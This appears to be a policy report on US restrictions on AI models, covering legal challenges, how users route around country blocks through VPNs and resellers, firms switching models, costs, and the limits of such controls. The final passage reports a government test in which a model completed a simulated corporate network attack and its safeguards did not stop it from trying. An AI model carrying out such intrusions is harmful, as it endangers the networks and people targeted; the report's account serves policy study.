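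One possible challenge is that the control violates the Constitution. Courts are very reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a developer could still argue that a licence requirement for weights is a prior restraint on speech.

The other claim is that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed, and that the agency must normally have violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Section 4817's ban on controlling exempt materials is therefore especially useful to a challenger, because if weights are informational materials, Commerce would be doing something Congress expressly prohibited. The objection that Commerce stretched section 744.22(b) from a few countries' military intelligence services to the whole world is persuasive as a reading of the rules, but it is less suited to this kind of lawsuit because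 it concerns a regulation BIS wrote itself, not a statute.

A challenger also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the rule causes and a court can fix. An American developer that can't publish its model clearly has standing, and so does a website that has to remove one, but a user who simply dislikes the policy does not. In 2024 the Supreme Court said people who claim a right to hear someone else's speech need a specific connection to the speaker.

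In the New Jersey gun case, the plaintiffs also claimed a right to make their own guns. The trial court dismissed that claim, and Krause upheld the dismissal, because they hadn't alleged that any of them had tried and been unable to print one. A hobbyist who wants to challenge a ban on downloads should therefore name the model she wants, explain what she would use it for, and show that the ban stopped her from getting it.

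American users can bring cases that a foreign developer can't easily bring. Users sued over WeChat, and the creators who won in Pennsylvania had used TikTok to earn money and reach an audience. A researcher whose published work depends on a Chinese model might be a better plaintiff than the hobbyist, because she could claim both her own right to publish and her right to receive the weights.

### How different bans would probably fare

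| Ban | Main objection | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for publishing weights that fail a published danger test | Prior restraint | Survives if it has clear criteria, deadlines and court review |
| Private letter that stops one developer from publishing | Prior restraint; excess of authority | Uncertain, and depends heavily on whether weights are speech |
| IEEPA order against downloading Chinese models | Berman amendment | Slightly more likely to fail than survive |
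| Act of Congress against a named Chinese app | Users' right to receive information | Survives if Congress has good evidence about data |
| Act of Congress against all Chinese AI, including research papers | Right to receive information; excessive breadth | Fails for papers, uncertain for weights |

*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. That seems right for broad bans, but perhaps too pessimistic about rules based on what a model can do. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts should uphold laws like California's SB 1047. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to either rule out certain extreme dangers or take precautions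 against them.

All of these predictions depend on questions that courts have not answered. The Supreme Court has never decided when the First Amendment covers computer code. No court has ruled on whether weights are speech or informational materials. The one lawsuit that could have settled whether hosted access is an export ended without a decision.

Part of the reason is that the federal government can change a rule before a court rules against it. It relaxed its encryption controls before the full appeals court could rule on Bernstein's case, and in 2018 it settled with Defense Distributed. When the company sued the State Department again, Judge Pitman (2023), in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, dismissed its request to stop the controls because responsibility for the gun files had moved to the Commerce Department. Pitman found that the government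 hadn't made the change to escape the lawsuit, but the company still got no ruling on the controls themselves. The federal government can't end the New Jersey case by changing a federal rule, so that dispute over gun files may give the Supreme Court its first chance to decide when code is speech.

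## What do individuals do when a model is blocked?

Many people who already rely on an AI model start looking for a way around a block within days. Others switch to a different model or give up, but no study seems to have measured how many people do each. The best evidence comes from Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 and from scientific papers written in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it. Both are natural experiments, in which researchers compare people affected by a rule with similar people who weren't. Both involve early models, from a time when users had fewer good alternatives than they have now.

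What a user can do depends on whether the model has open weights:

| Response | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | Possible | Possible |
| Switch | Another developer's model | Another model |
| Get round the block | A hidden location or a resold account | A foreign download site or host, or a friend's copy |
| Download before the ban | Impossible, because users never get the file | Possible if the ban comes with some warning |
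| Run it at home | Impossible unless the weights leak | Possible with enough fast memory |

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Italians regained access on April 28, after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study how much programmers depended on it. They followed over 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. The method assumes that without the ban, Italian output would have changed in the same way as output in the other three countries.

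The ban had no significant effect on how much code Italians produced overall. Users with newer accounts, whom the economists treat as less experienced, became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. But Italians as a group resolved fewer reported problems, which is a more routine task.

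Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes were slowing beginners down. That was plausible in 2023, but models now write far better code, so a similar ban today would probably hurt programmers' productivity much more.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, reported as its headline result that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days. That figure came from a smaller sample and covered only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%, but their other activity didn't change significantly. The 2024 paper replaces this version and drops the 50% figure.

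*Beyond Code* (2025) finds that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week of the same ban. The studies' results may differ because they measure output differently. None of them can show what a year-long ban would do.

The evidence on circumvention is more consistent. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were an estimated 52 points higher on Google's relative scale than they would have been without it. The average increase over that week was 21 points, and most of it had faded within three more days. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by roughly 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

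Kreitmeir and Raschky think searches for VPNs and Tor faded because people had already got around the block. That seems likely for some, but others may have lost interest, and a search doesn't show that someone gained access. Many employers prohibit these tools on their networks, so people probably used them mostly at home.

Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built partly on OpenAI's technology, which stayed available throughout. The economists list Google's Bard as another alternative, but Google had opened Bard only in the United States and Britain by then. Italians therefore had fewer substitutes than the paper suggests, and far fewer than they would have today.

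### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China also restricts it. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether scientists in such countries used ChatGPT less than scientists elsewhere.

The researchers couldn't observe use directly, so they looked for traces of it in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions. Early ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", which made the versions easier to tell apart. They ran the classifier on preprints from three large collections, mainly in biology, medicine, physics, mathematics and computer science.

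By August 2023, a classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of preprints from countries with legal access. After adjusting for subject and month, use in blocked countries was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher in the other fields. The gap appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public in China at the end of that month, so a legal Chinese chatbot is unlikely to explain it.

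In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when there were few other chatbots to confuse it with, the researchers found no significant gap. This is a weak test because few scientists were using ChatGPT to write abstracts yet, so a block had little use to prevent. The classifier flagged only about 3% of the biology and medicine preprints from those weeks, compared with 2% before ChatGPT existed.

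A bigger problem is that Chinese scientists may want ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere, because it helps them write in English. Bao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and again found no sign that the block reduced use. But China differs from countries such as South Korea in many other ways, so Chinese scientists might have used ChatGPT even more without the block. The study shows only that a country block didn't keep ChatGPT rare among scientists.

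Scientists are also unusual users. They are often good with computers, and publishing in English matters a great deal to their careers. Polishing an abstract takes only a few requests, so even slow or unreliable access is enough. A company building a product on ChatGPT would need much better access. The study's data also end in March 2024, four months before OpenAI acted more firmly against users in unsupported countries. Price (2025) notes in *Where There's a Will There's a Way* that the paper has since appeared in the journal Quantitative Science Studies.

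### Buying access from a reseller

OpenAI tightened its block in July 2024 because it kept detecting requests from China. Anthropic doesn't sell there either. But people in China can buy access from resellers, which pool accounts they hold with US developers and forward their customers' requests, so the developer sees only the reseller's server.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, mostly by authors in places like China. In its initial sample of papers from two 2024 AI conferences, 21 of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API (23%) used a reseller at least once. These projects were by AI researchers who had published their code, so the share among ordinary users could be quite different.

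*80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a security company, confirmed 10,867 reseller servers in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. Some of that increase may come from better detection. The number of customers is harder to estimate. In one group of 304 servers, Team Cymru saw connections from over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per server. If all 80,000 servers were equally busy, about a million addresses would be connecting to them. This is only a rough guess, because a whole office can share one address and one customer can use several servers.

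The traffic seems to come largely from heavy users. Those 4,000 addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days, or 3.5 gigabytes each, which is far more than anyone could type. Coding tools that resend long files with every request could produce this much traffic, as could companies collecting answers for distillation. Team Cymru couldn't read the requests, so it couldn't tell which was responsible. In either case, the number of servers is a poor measure of how many private individuals get around the block.

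Customers in China can buy resold access to Claude for about a tenth of Anthropic's price, according to Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026), which cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. 안 (2026) gives the same figure in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*. The trade is fairly open. An occupant of one Beijing office building said in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models.

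This discount makes it harder to tell how much of the market exists because of the block. A student in Beijing who can get $100 worth of Claude for $10 might buy from a reseller even if Anthropic sold to China directly. There also seems to be no count of resold accounts from before July 2024 for comparison. Part of the market predates July 2024, since Bao and colleagues describe people selling accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay access soon after ChatGPT's launch.

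### What the cheap version costs

Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit promotional offers and academic discounts. Markovic adds that some account sellers may use stolen credentials. Resellers can also save money by giving customers a different model from the one they paid for.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether 24 models sold by three popular resellers were the models advertised. They sent each one a set of questions designed to identify a model by how it answers, and compared the results with those from the official version. Eleven of the 24 failed the identity test, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the researchers used it through Google but about 37% through each of the resellers.

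A failed test is good evidence of a swap, but not proof, and an accuracy gap alone could also come from a technical fault. Either way, someone who uses "Gemini" to revise for a medical exam would get a lot of wrong answers, and would probably blame Google. The audit covers only three of the 17 resellers, so the others may be better or worse.

Customers have little protection. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper. Anyone who had paid in advance would have had trouble getting their money back.

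The loss of privacy may be a bigger problem than the expense. A reseller can read whatever passes through its server, and the latest version of the most common reseller software includes a feature for auditing customers' prompts. A programmer who uses such a service at work may be giving her employer's code to an anonymous reseller. Some VPNs, especially free ones, also pose significant privacy and security risks, according to a paper from the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington.

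Getting round a block can also have legal consequences, which differ a lot between countries. But most people who buy from resellers are probably more likely to get a bad model, lose a deposit or have their data leaked than to face a court case.

### Giving up

People who give up on a blocked model barely show up in data on VPNs and resellers. The best evidence about them comes from an experiment on news censorship, in which Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet from 2015 to 2017. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* gives the sample as 1,400 students, while Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives 1,800.

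*The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) reports that free access alone didn't lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Students who were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They spent only 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students with access alone, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes a tool for getting round censorship. But by the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

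Chatbots are useful for homework and office work, so more people would go to some trouble to get one than to read about foreign politics. Prior use probably matters in both cases. People who have come to value a service may pay to keep it, but they rarely miss one they have never tried. If so, a ban a few days after launch, as with Fable 5 in June 2026, should lead fewer people to circumvent it than a ban on a model they have used daily for a year. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI models.

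### Switching to a service that ignores the rule

Since 2023, more than 20 US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Some large sites complied and others didn't, which makes it possible to see where people went.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that passed age-verification laws with a weighted combination of states that had no such law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. The study's preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), reports that these results held up across 3,200 estimates.

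These percentages have different baselines, so they can't show whether more people switched sites or turned to VPNs. The researchers think total use probably fell, which would mean some people gave up. Searches for the two sites track actual visits well, but Google's data doesn't distinguish teenagers from adults.

The result applies best to open-weight models. If American download sites removed a Chinese model and a foreign site kept it, many users would probably go to the foreign site. For a closed model, the only equivalent is a reseller, and people would probably be more likely to switch to a legal competitor, since a user who loses Claude can open ChatGPT within a minute.

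Users who lose access to a service may move to one the government likes no better. When Americans expected to lose TikTok in January 2025, more than three million of them moved to Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app, within two days, though only briefly, according to a preprint by Lang and colleagues. Banning only DeepSeek could similarly send some of its users to Alibaba's Qwen.

The public evidence doesn't show how the 2025 bans on DeepSeek affected its use. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, tracked visits to US and Chinese AI websites in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025, which includes the first months of the bans. But website visits don't count use through phone apps or private copies of the model. The bans also began when public excitement about DeepSeek was at its peak, so use might have fallen soon afterwards anyway. In South Korea, people who already had the app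 could keep using it, so even a perfect count of users might have shown little change.

### Downloading ahead of a ban

Saving a copy of an open-weight model in case of a ban is cheap. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 mostly at 8 bits per parameter, so the download is about 700 gigabytes, or 5.6 million megabits. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, it takes about 16 hours:

5,600,000 ÷ 100 = 56,000 seconds ≈ 16 hours

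A 4-bit version of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash is roughly 142 gigabytes and would take about three hours to download. People can therefore wait until a ban is certain, as long as it comes with some notice. Senator Hawley's import ban would have started 180 days after becoming law. If an order took effect overnight, like the one in June 2026, only people who had downloaded the model because of a rumour would have a copy.

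There is little evidence on how many people act on such rumours. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported in July 2026 that the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had raised interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. More interest doesn't necessarily mean more downloads, and people may have wanted to replace the closed models rather than keep a reserve copy.

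*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, a leading site for open models. This shows that the models were already popular, but not whether anyone was stockpiling them. Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of people downloading, because a company's servers may fetch the same file many times.

Hardly anyone has enough fast memory at home to run a saved model of this size, so most people could only run a much smaller one. That might be good enough to translate a letter or summarise a report, but it would be a poor replacement for Fable 5. Running a model at home does have a clear advantage over using a reseller, since users' questions can stay on their own computer.

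### Avoiding models that are still legal

Some people will probably stop using models that no rule forbids. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which doesn't forbid downloading its models. But a hobbyist who hears that the company is blacklisted, and that export violations can mean 20 years in prison, might well assume that using its model is illegal and delete it. No study seems to have measured how common this is for AI models.

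The age-verification laws offer only weak evidence. The largest site that complied let adults in Louisiana use it if they proved their age, but it blocked everyone in most other states with such laws, so the fall in searches for it doesn't show how many adults an identity check deterred. Economist George Ford of the Phoenix Center found that searches for VPNs rose 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks. He argues that such laws may burden adults more than they protect minors, who seem to use VPNs more than adults do. Ford calculates that to pass the relevant constitutional test, a law would have to deter more than 25 minors for every adult it deters.

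That ratio depends on a judgement that adults' rights and harm to minors deserve equal weight. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* says the study repeats a familiar argument about VPNs and makes well-known mistakes. An identity check probably deters some people who are entitled to pass it, but neither study shows how many. If AI developers responded to another order like June's by asking for passports, they could also deter Americans who are entitled to use Fable 5 but don't want to upload one.

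An unclear rule may work differently from an identity check, because people can ignore a rule they don't expect anyone to enforce. The researchers found by the audit of resellers had left the resellers' addresses in public code, attached to papers with their names on them. They don't seem to have worried much about breaking OpenAI's terms, if they knew the terms. But the audit could only find people who left such traces, so it would have missed anyone more cautious.

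Deterrence probably depends most on what a person has to lose. A foreign student on a US visa or a scientist with a federal grant has good reason to avoid anything that might break the rules, while an anonymous reseller doesn't. So a vague rule may deter careful people who were never its target and have little effect on the companies that use resellers for distillation. A government can avoid some of this by announcing who is not covered, as the Commerce Department did in 2024 when it told Kaspersky's American users that they would face no penalty.

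## How do firms change what they use and build on?

A firm that loses access to an AI model may have to repair a product that relies on it, while an individual can open another chatbot. DoorDash told Congress that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months. Most of the public evidence on how firms handle this risk comes from a few American companies and one marketplace for AI models.

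### Chinese models inside American products

The joint House report of November 2026 has the most detailed account of American firms using Chinese open-weight models. The report argues for keeping these models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, so its examples may have been chosen because they are striking. Bot Mutiny notes that the report calls its three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". But many of the details came from the companies themselves.

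Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a "non-trivial" way. It counted any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so its total spending on them could have been as low as $125,000. It said it could drop most of them almost immediately, though one would take six months.

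Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model. A firm that had banned Chinese models could have been using one through Cursor without knowing.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so no invoice or contract shows what they use. Prokerala points out that spending figures therefore reveal little about how widely Chinese models are used. All three companies gave the committees documents and briefings, but none responded immediately to Smalley's request for comment on the finished report.

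The firms' reasons are fairly ordinary. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its chatbot because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said he had moved his company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it performed much better.

Firms that want to adapt a model and run it themselves also have few American options. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees say they also examined whether US policy spares companies from choosing between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. Their own evidence indicates that US policy doesn't yet do this.

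### How far the shift has gone

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API, publishes the most widely used figures on adoption. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of the platform's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data, adds that seven of the ten largest open-weight developers on the platform are Chinese, and that these seven together account for 83% of open-weight tokens.

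Closed-weight models still received nearly three-quarters of spending. Together, these figures imply that the average closed-weight token cost about ten times as much as the average open-weight one, though free open models may exaggerate the gap. The average price on the platform fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million paid tokens between early January and late November. Customers moving to cheaper open-weight models accounted for only 28% of that fall, while reuse of already processed text, which is much cheaper, accounted for 33%.

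OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, though. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider, and that use doesn't appear in these figures. The State of AI, a website unconnected with OpenRouter's report, warns that the data have influenced investors and Congress even though they come from one company's transaction log.

Interviews with executives suggest a much slower change. In August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open-weight models were "far from the norm" in large organisations, except in niches such as highly regulated industries. An AI executive at the consultancy PwC told him that clients were experimenting with the models but not yet using them at scale. Both accounts are probably accurate, because developers who choose a model for each request have moved quickly while most big firms are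 still testing.

### Where developers went in June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June offers a rare look at what developers do when a model suddenly becomes unavailable. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used OpenRouter's daily data to estimate each model developer's share of traffic over four weeks. Anthropic switched the models off on the evening of June 12, during the second week.

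| Week | Total tokens | Anthropic | OpenAI | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 28.9% |
| June 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 2.9% | 0% | 24.5% |
| June 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| June 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 22.1% |

Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable launched to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, but that was still over a fifth more than the about 4.6 trillion it had in the week before the launch. The post concludes that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 took Anthropic's business, which is possible, but these figures don't establish it.

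Zhipu's zero is also wrong. The table seems to count only GLM-5.2, but the post's daily figures also show about 63 billion tokens a day in early June for an older model, GLM-5.1. With both models included, Zhipu's share rose from just under 2% of the total to about 7%.

The timing suggests that Zhipu's traffic jumped more because of its new model than because of the Fable shutdown. Over the three days after Anthropic switched Fable off, Zhipu's traffic was below its usual level. It jumped on June 16, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, which cost about a tenth as much as Fable. The post says the jump came one day after the ban, but it came four days after. Some developers may have tried GLM-5.2 because they had just lost Fable, but a good, cheap model would have attracted customers anyway.

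Many Fable users probably moved to Opus 4.8, but this wouldn't appear in shares by company because both models are Anthropic's. Few firms can have built much on Fable in three days. The post cites a Reuters report in which an analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would add GLM-5.2 as one option among several.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic regained the lost share, because the post's data stop at the end of June, before Fable returned. OpenRouter's annual figures show that closed-weight models as a group kept losing share until late November, but a decline that large could easily hide a modest rebound for Anthropic in July.

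### Listing models and keeping a spare

DoorDash could tell Congress how many Chinese model families it had approved, so it evidently keeps some kind of list. Firms have a harder time identifying the models inside products they buy from others, as Cursor's customers learned.

A firm can know its supplier and still not know which model it is using. Software often specifies a model by an alias such as "latest", and the developer decides which model that alias refers to. In its June note, Greenberg Traurig advised firms to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to Fable or Mythos. It also told them to ask whether an outside provider might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless they intervened.

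Many firms are adding a second supplier mainly to save money. SmartBear, which makes tools for software teams, has been testing whether it can send some of its prompts to open-weight models. Its head of AI told Kulp that these models could cut costs and delays, and would avoid the risk that an AI lab launches a product competing with SmartBear's own. According to The State of AI, an executive at the cloud company Vercel told CNBC that teams generally send each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough. A firm that already does this can drop a supplier more easily, because its software already connects to another and its engineers have compared the results.

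The backup model also has to be independent of the main one. A firm that bought Fable through both Amazon and Google would still have lost it in June, because Anthropic switched off the model itself. A backup from a second American developer is better, but the US government can restrict both developers. Two weeks after the Fable shutdown, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The most independent backup is a model whose weights are stored on the firm's own server.

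Firms that run their own copy of a model have to maintain servers, fix faults and decide when to replace an ageing model. They also depend on a licence. The House Homeland Security Committee found stricter terms in some new Chinese licences, but these normally wouldn't affect a copy that a firm already holds under an older licence.

Firms need to test even a good backup model before relying on it. Greenberg Traurig lists promises to customers, limits on where data may go, and industry rules among the things to check before switching. A bank that has validated one model for loan documents, for example, can't move to another without validating that one too.

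### What a replacement costs

The House report gives enough detail for a rough estimate. Suppose a company of Airbnb's size had to replace an open-weight model with a closed one, on these assumptions:

- It handles 330,000 tasks a day, the sum of Airbnb's exchanges and summaries.
- Each task takes 3,500 tokens, roughly OpenRouter's average for requests from accounts that behave like human users.
- The old model costs $0.20 per million tokens and the new one $2, which reflects the tenfold gap on OpenRouter.
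- Three engineers, who each cost $250,000 a year, need six months to make the change.

The company would use about 422 billion tokens a year:

330,000 × 3,500 × 365 ≈ 422 billion

Airbnb's annual bill would rise by roughly $760,000, from about $84,000 to $840,000. The engineers would add $375,000, bringing the first-year increase to about $1.1 million. Airbnb could easily afford this, since its revenue is over $11 billion a year. The estimate leaves out business lost if the new model works badly, which could matter more than the direct costs.

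The price per token can also mislead, because some models need far more tokens than others for the same task. *Quantitative Analysis* reports about 42,000 tokens per task for GLM-5.2 and 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the replacement in this example reduced token use by the same proportion, its annual bill would be about $320,000, and the increase would be less than a third of the first estimate.

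For a company with one-hundredth of the traffic, the token bill would rise by about $7,600 a year, while one engineer working on the change for a month would cost about $21,000. Labour would therefore be the main expense for a small firm. A large firm would spend more on tokens, which helps explain why big companies care so much about price. A start-up may care more about how quickly it can rewrite its software.

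### Foreign staff and supplier contracts

An order like the one in June might require an employer to keep a model from some of its own staff. Anthropic faced this problem with its foreign employees, but its customers did not, because Anthropic cut off everyone's access.

A customer that had to separate American and foreign staff could put a gateway between its software and the model. The gateway would check each user's status and send foreign employees' requests to an unrestricted model. But if an AI agent prepares a report overnight for a team of Americans, Canadians and Indians, the gateway has no single user to check. The simplest solution would be to remove the whole team's access, but the American members would then lose a tool they could still legally use.

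A contract can specify who bears the loss if a government order cuts off a model, but it can't guarantee access, because the supplier has to obey the order whatever it has promised. A customer could ask for a refund of prepaid fees, immediate notice of any order, the right to end the contract early, and access to an older model in the meantime. It should also avoid promising its own customers a particular model by name. Contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to tell how common these terms have become since June. Large buyers can negotiate them, while small ones usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

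### Limits that providers set themselves

In September 2025, nine months before the government's order, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. It had restricted access mainly by location, which let Chinese companies use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

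Under this rule, a Singapore software firm with a 60% owner in Shenzhen can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. Two months after the change, ByteDance's coding tool Trae dropped Claude for its users outside China but kept models from OpenAI and Google. Those users lost Claude because of who owned their supplier, regardless of where they were or who owned them.

Under the rule, a European start-up built on Claude would also lose access if it sold a majority stake to a Chinese company, so it would have to move to another model before the sale or accept a lower price.

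Zhou describes the defences against distillation that Anthropic added in October 2026. Customers can no longer freely edit the record of a conversation, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning. A two-stage system looks for bulk copying. Customers suspected of it first get lower limits and may then lose their accounts. Anthropic also charges for some malicious requests even if they return nothing usable. It says these measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%.

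Access restrictions also cause some problems for legitimate customers, as Anthropic acknowledges. A developer's tool that shortens old messages to save money might stop working properly. A company that asks Claude to sort 100,000 support tickets sends many similar requests in a short time, which could look like distillation.

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per account, up to 1,000 of every million honest customers could be flagged. If it is per request, an agent that sends 10,000 requests a day could trigger up to ten false alarms a day. Either way, most customers will notice nothing, but a small firm that loses its only model by mistake could be in serious trouble. A quick appeal would help such a firm more than a slightly lower error rate.

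Anthropic wants other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, since otherwise the copying will move elsewhere. That is reasonable from its point of view, but it would make a second American supplier a less reliable backup for an honest customer, because behaviour that looks suspicious to one company would probably look suspicious to the others.

### Who can adapt, and who depends on foreigners

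Large firms have lawyers, their own servers and some power to negotiate, but they are also easier to pressure. The administration is considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly to "name and shame" them, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A household name like Airbnb has more to fear from that than a ten-person software company. Zhou expects federal contractors and regulated firms to use fewer Chinese models even where no rule requires it.

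Firms outside the United States and China rely on models that either government could restrict. After the June order, an obvious response is to build on Chinese open weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europeans who adopt them uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

For firms that run downloaded models, access restrictions threaten future releases more than the models they already have. If Beijing stopped Alibaba from publishing its next Qwen model, a firm in Lyon could keep running its current one and would have months to find a replacement.

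That possibility became more concrete in October. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, treats China's draft export controls as a sign that Beijing's attitude to open models may be changing, although the draft would still grant licences for open releases automatically. Some observers had expected tighter limits earlier. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to have open weights.

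Some governments are paying for national models to depend less on foreign AI, but many of these models start from foreign weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. Other projects used Meta's models and will need another source if Meta keeps its next ones closed. A national project can adapt a model to Polish or Danish law and keep running it whatever happens abroad, but it still needs someone else to publish the next base model.

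The United States would like such countries to buy American systems instead. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises a separate CNAS argument from April that many governments want to define AI sovereignty for themselves and are less interested in Washington's version. The June order probably made American hosted models harder to sell to those governments. A foreign ministry choosing a model for the next five years now has to consider that it could lose access without notice, even if the supplier has not broken the contract.

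## Do these restrictions achieve their aims?

Restrictions on AI models mostly provide a delay, and how useful that delay is depends on the aim. Governments want to keep capabilities from rival states, slow misuse, protect data and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. A rule can serve one of these aims and undermine another. The June 2026 order kept Mythos 5 from foreign intelligence services for a few weeks, but it also gave every foreign customer a reason to look for a supplier outside the United States.

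| Restriction | Rival states | Misuse | Data | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a US closed-weight model from foreigners | Delay of months at most | Delay of months at most | No effect | Pushes foreign customers to other suppliers |
| Ban on a Chinese app | Little effect | Little effect | Works fairly well | Small reduction |
| Ban on downloading Chinese weights | Little effect | Little effect, because attackers can ignore it | Little effect, because private copies send nothing back | Reduces it at home if there are good substitutes |
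| Limits on chip exports | Slow down training and large services | Slow down future models, not existing copies | No effect | Give China a reason to make its own chips |

### Before and after publication

Which of Khawam's chokepoints are left depends largely on whether the company has published the model's weights. While the weights are only on its servers, a single order can keep them there, and the company can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this is possible once the company publishes them.

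Governments may have only days between a warning about a model and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI (2026) and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The US and UK governments had this warning four days before the planned release, but they couldn't make Moonshot, a Beijing company, delay it.

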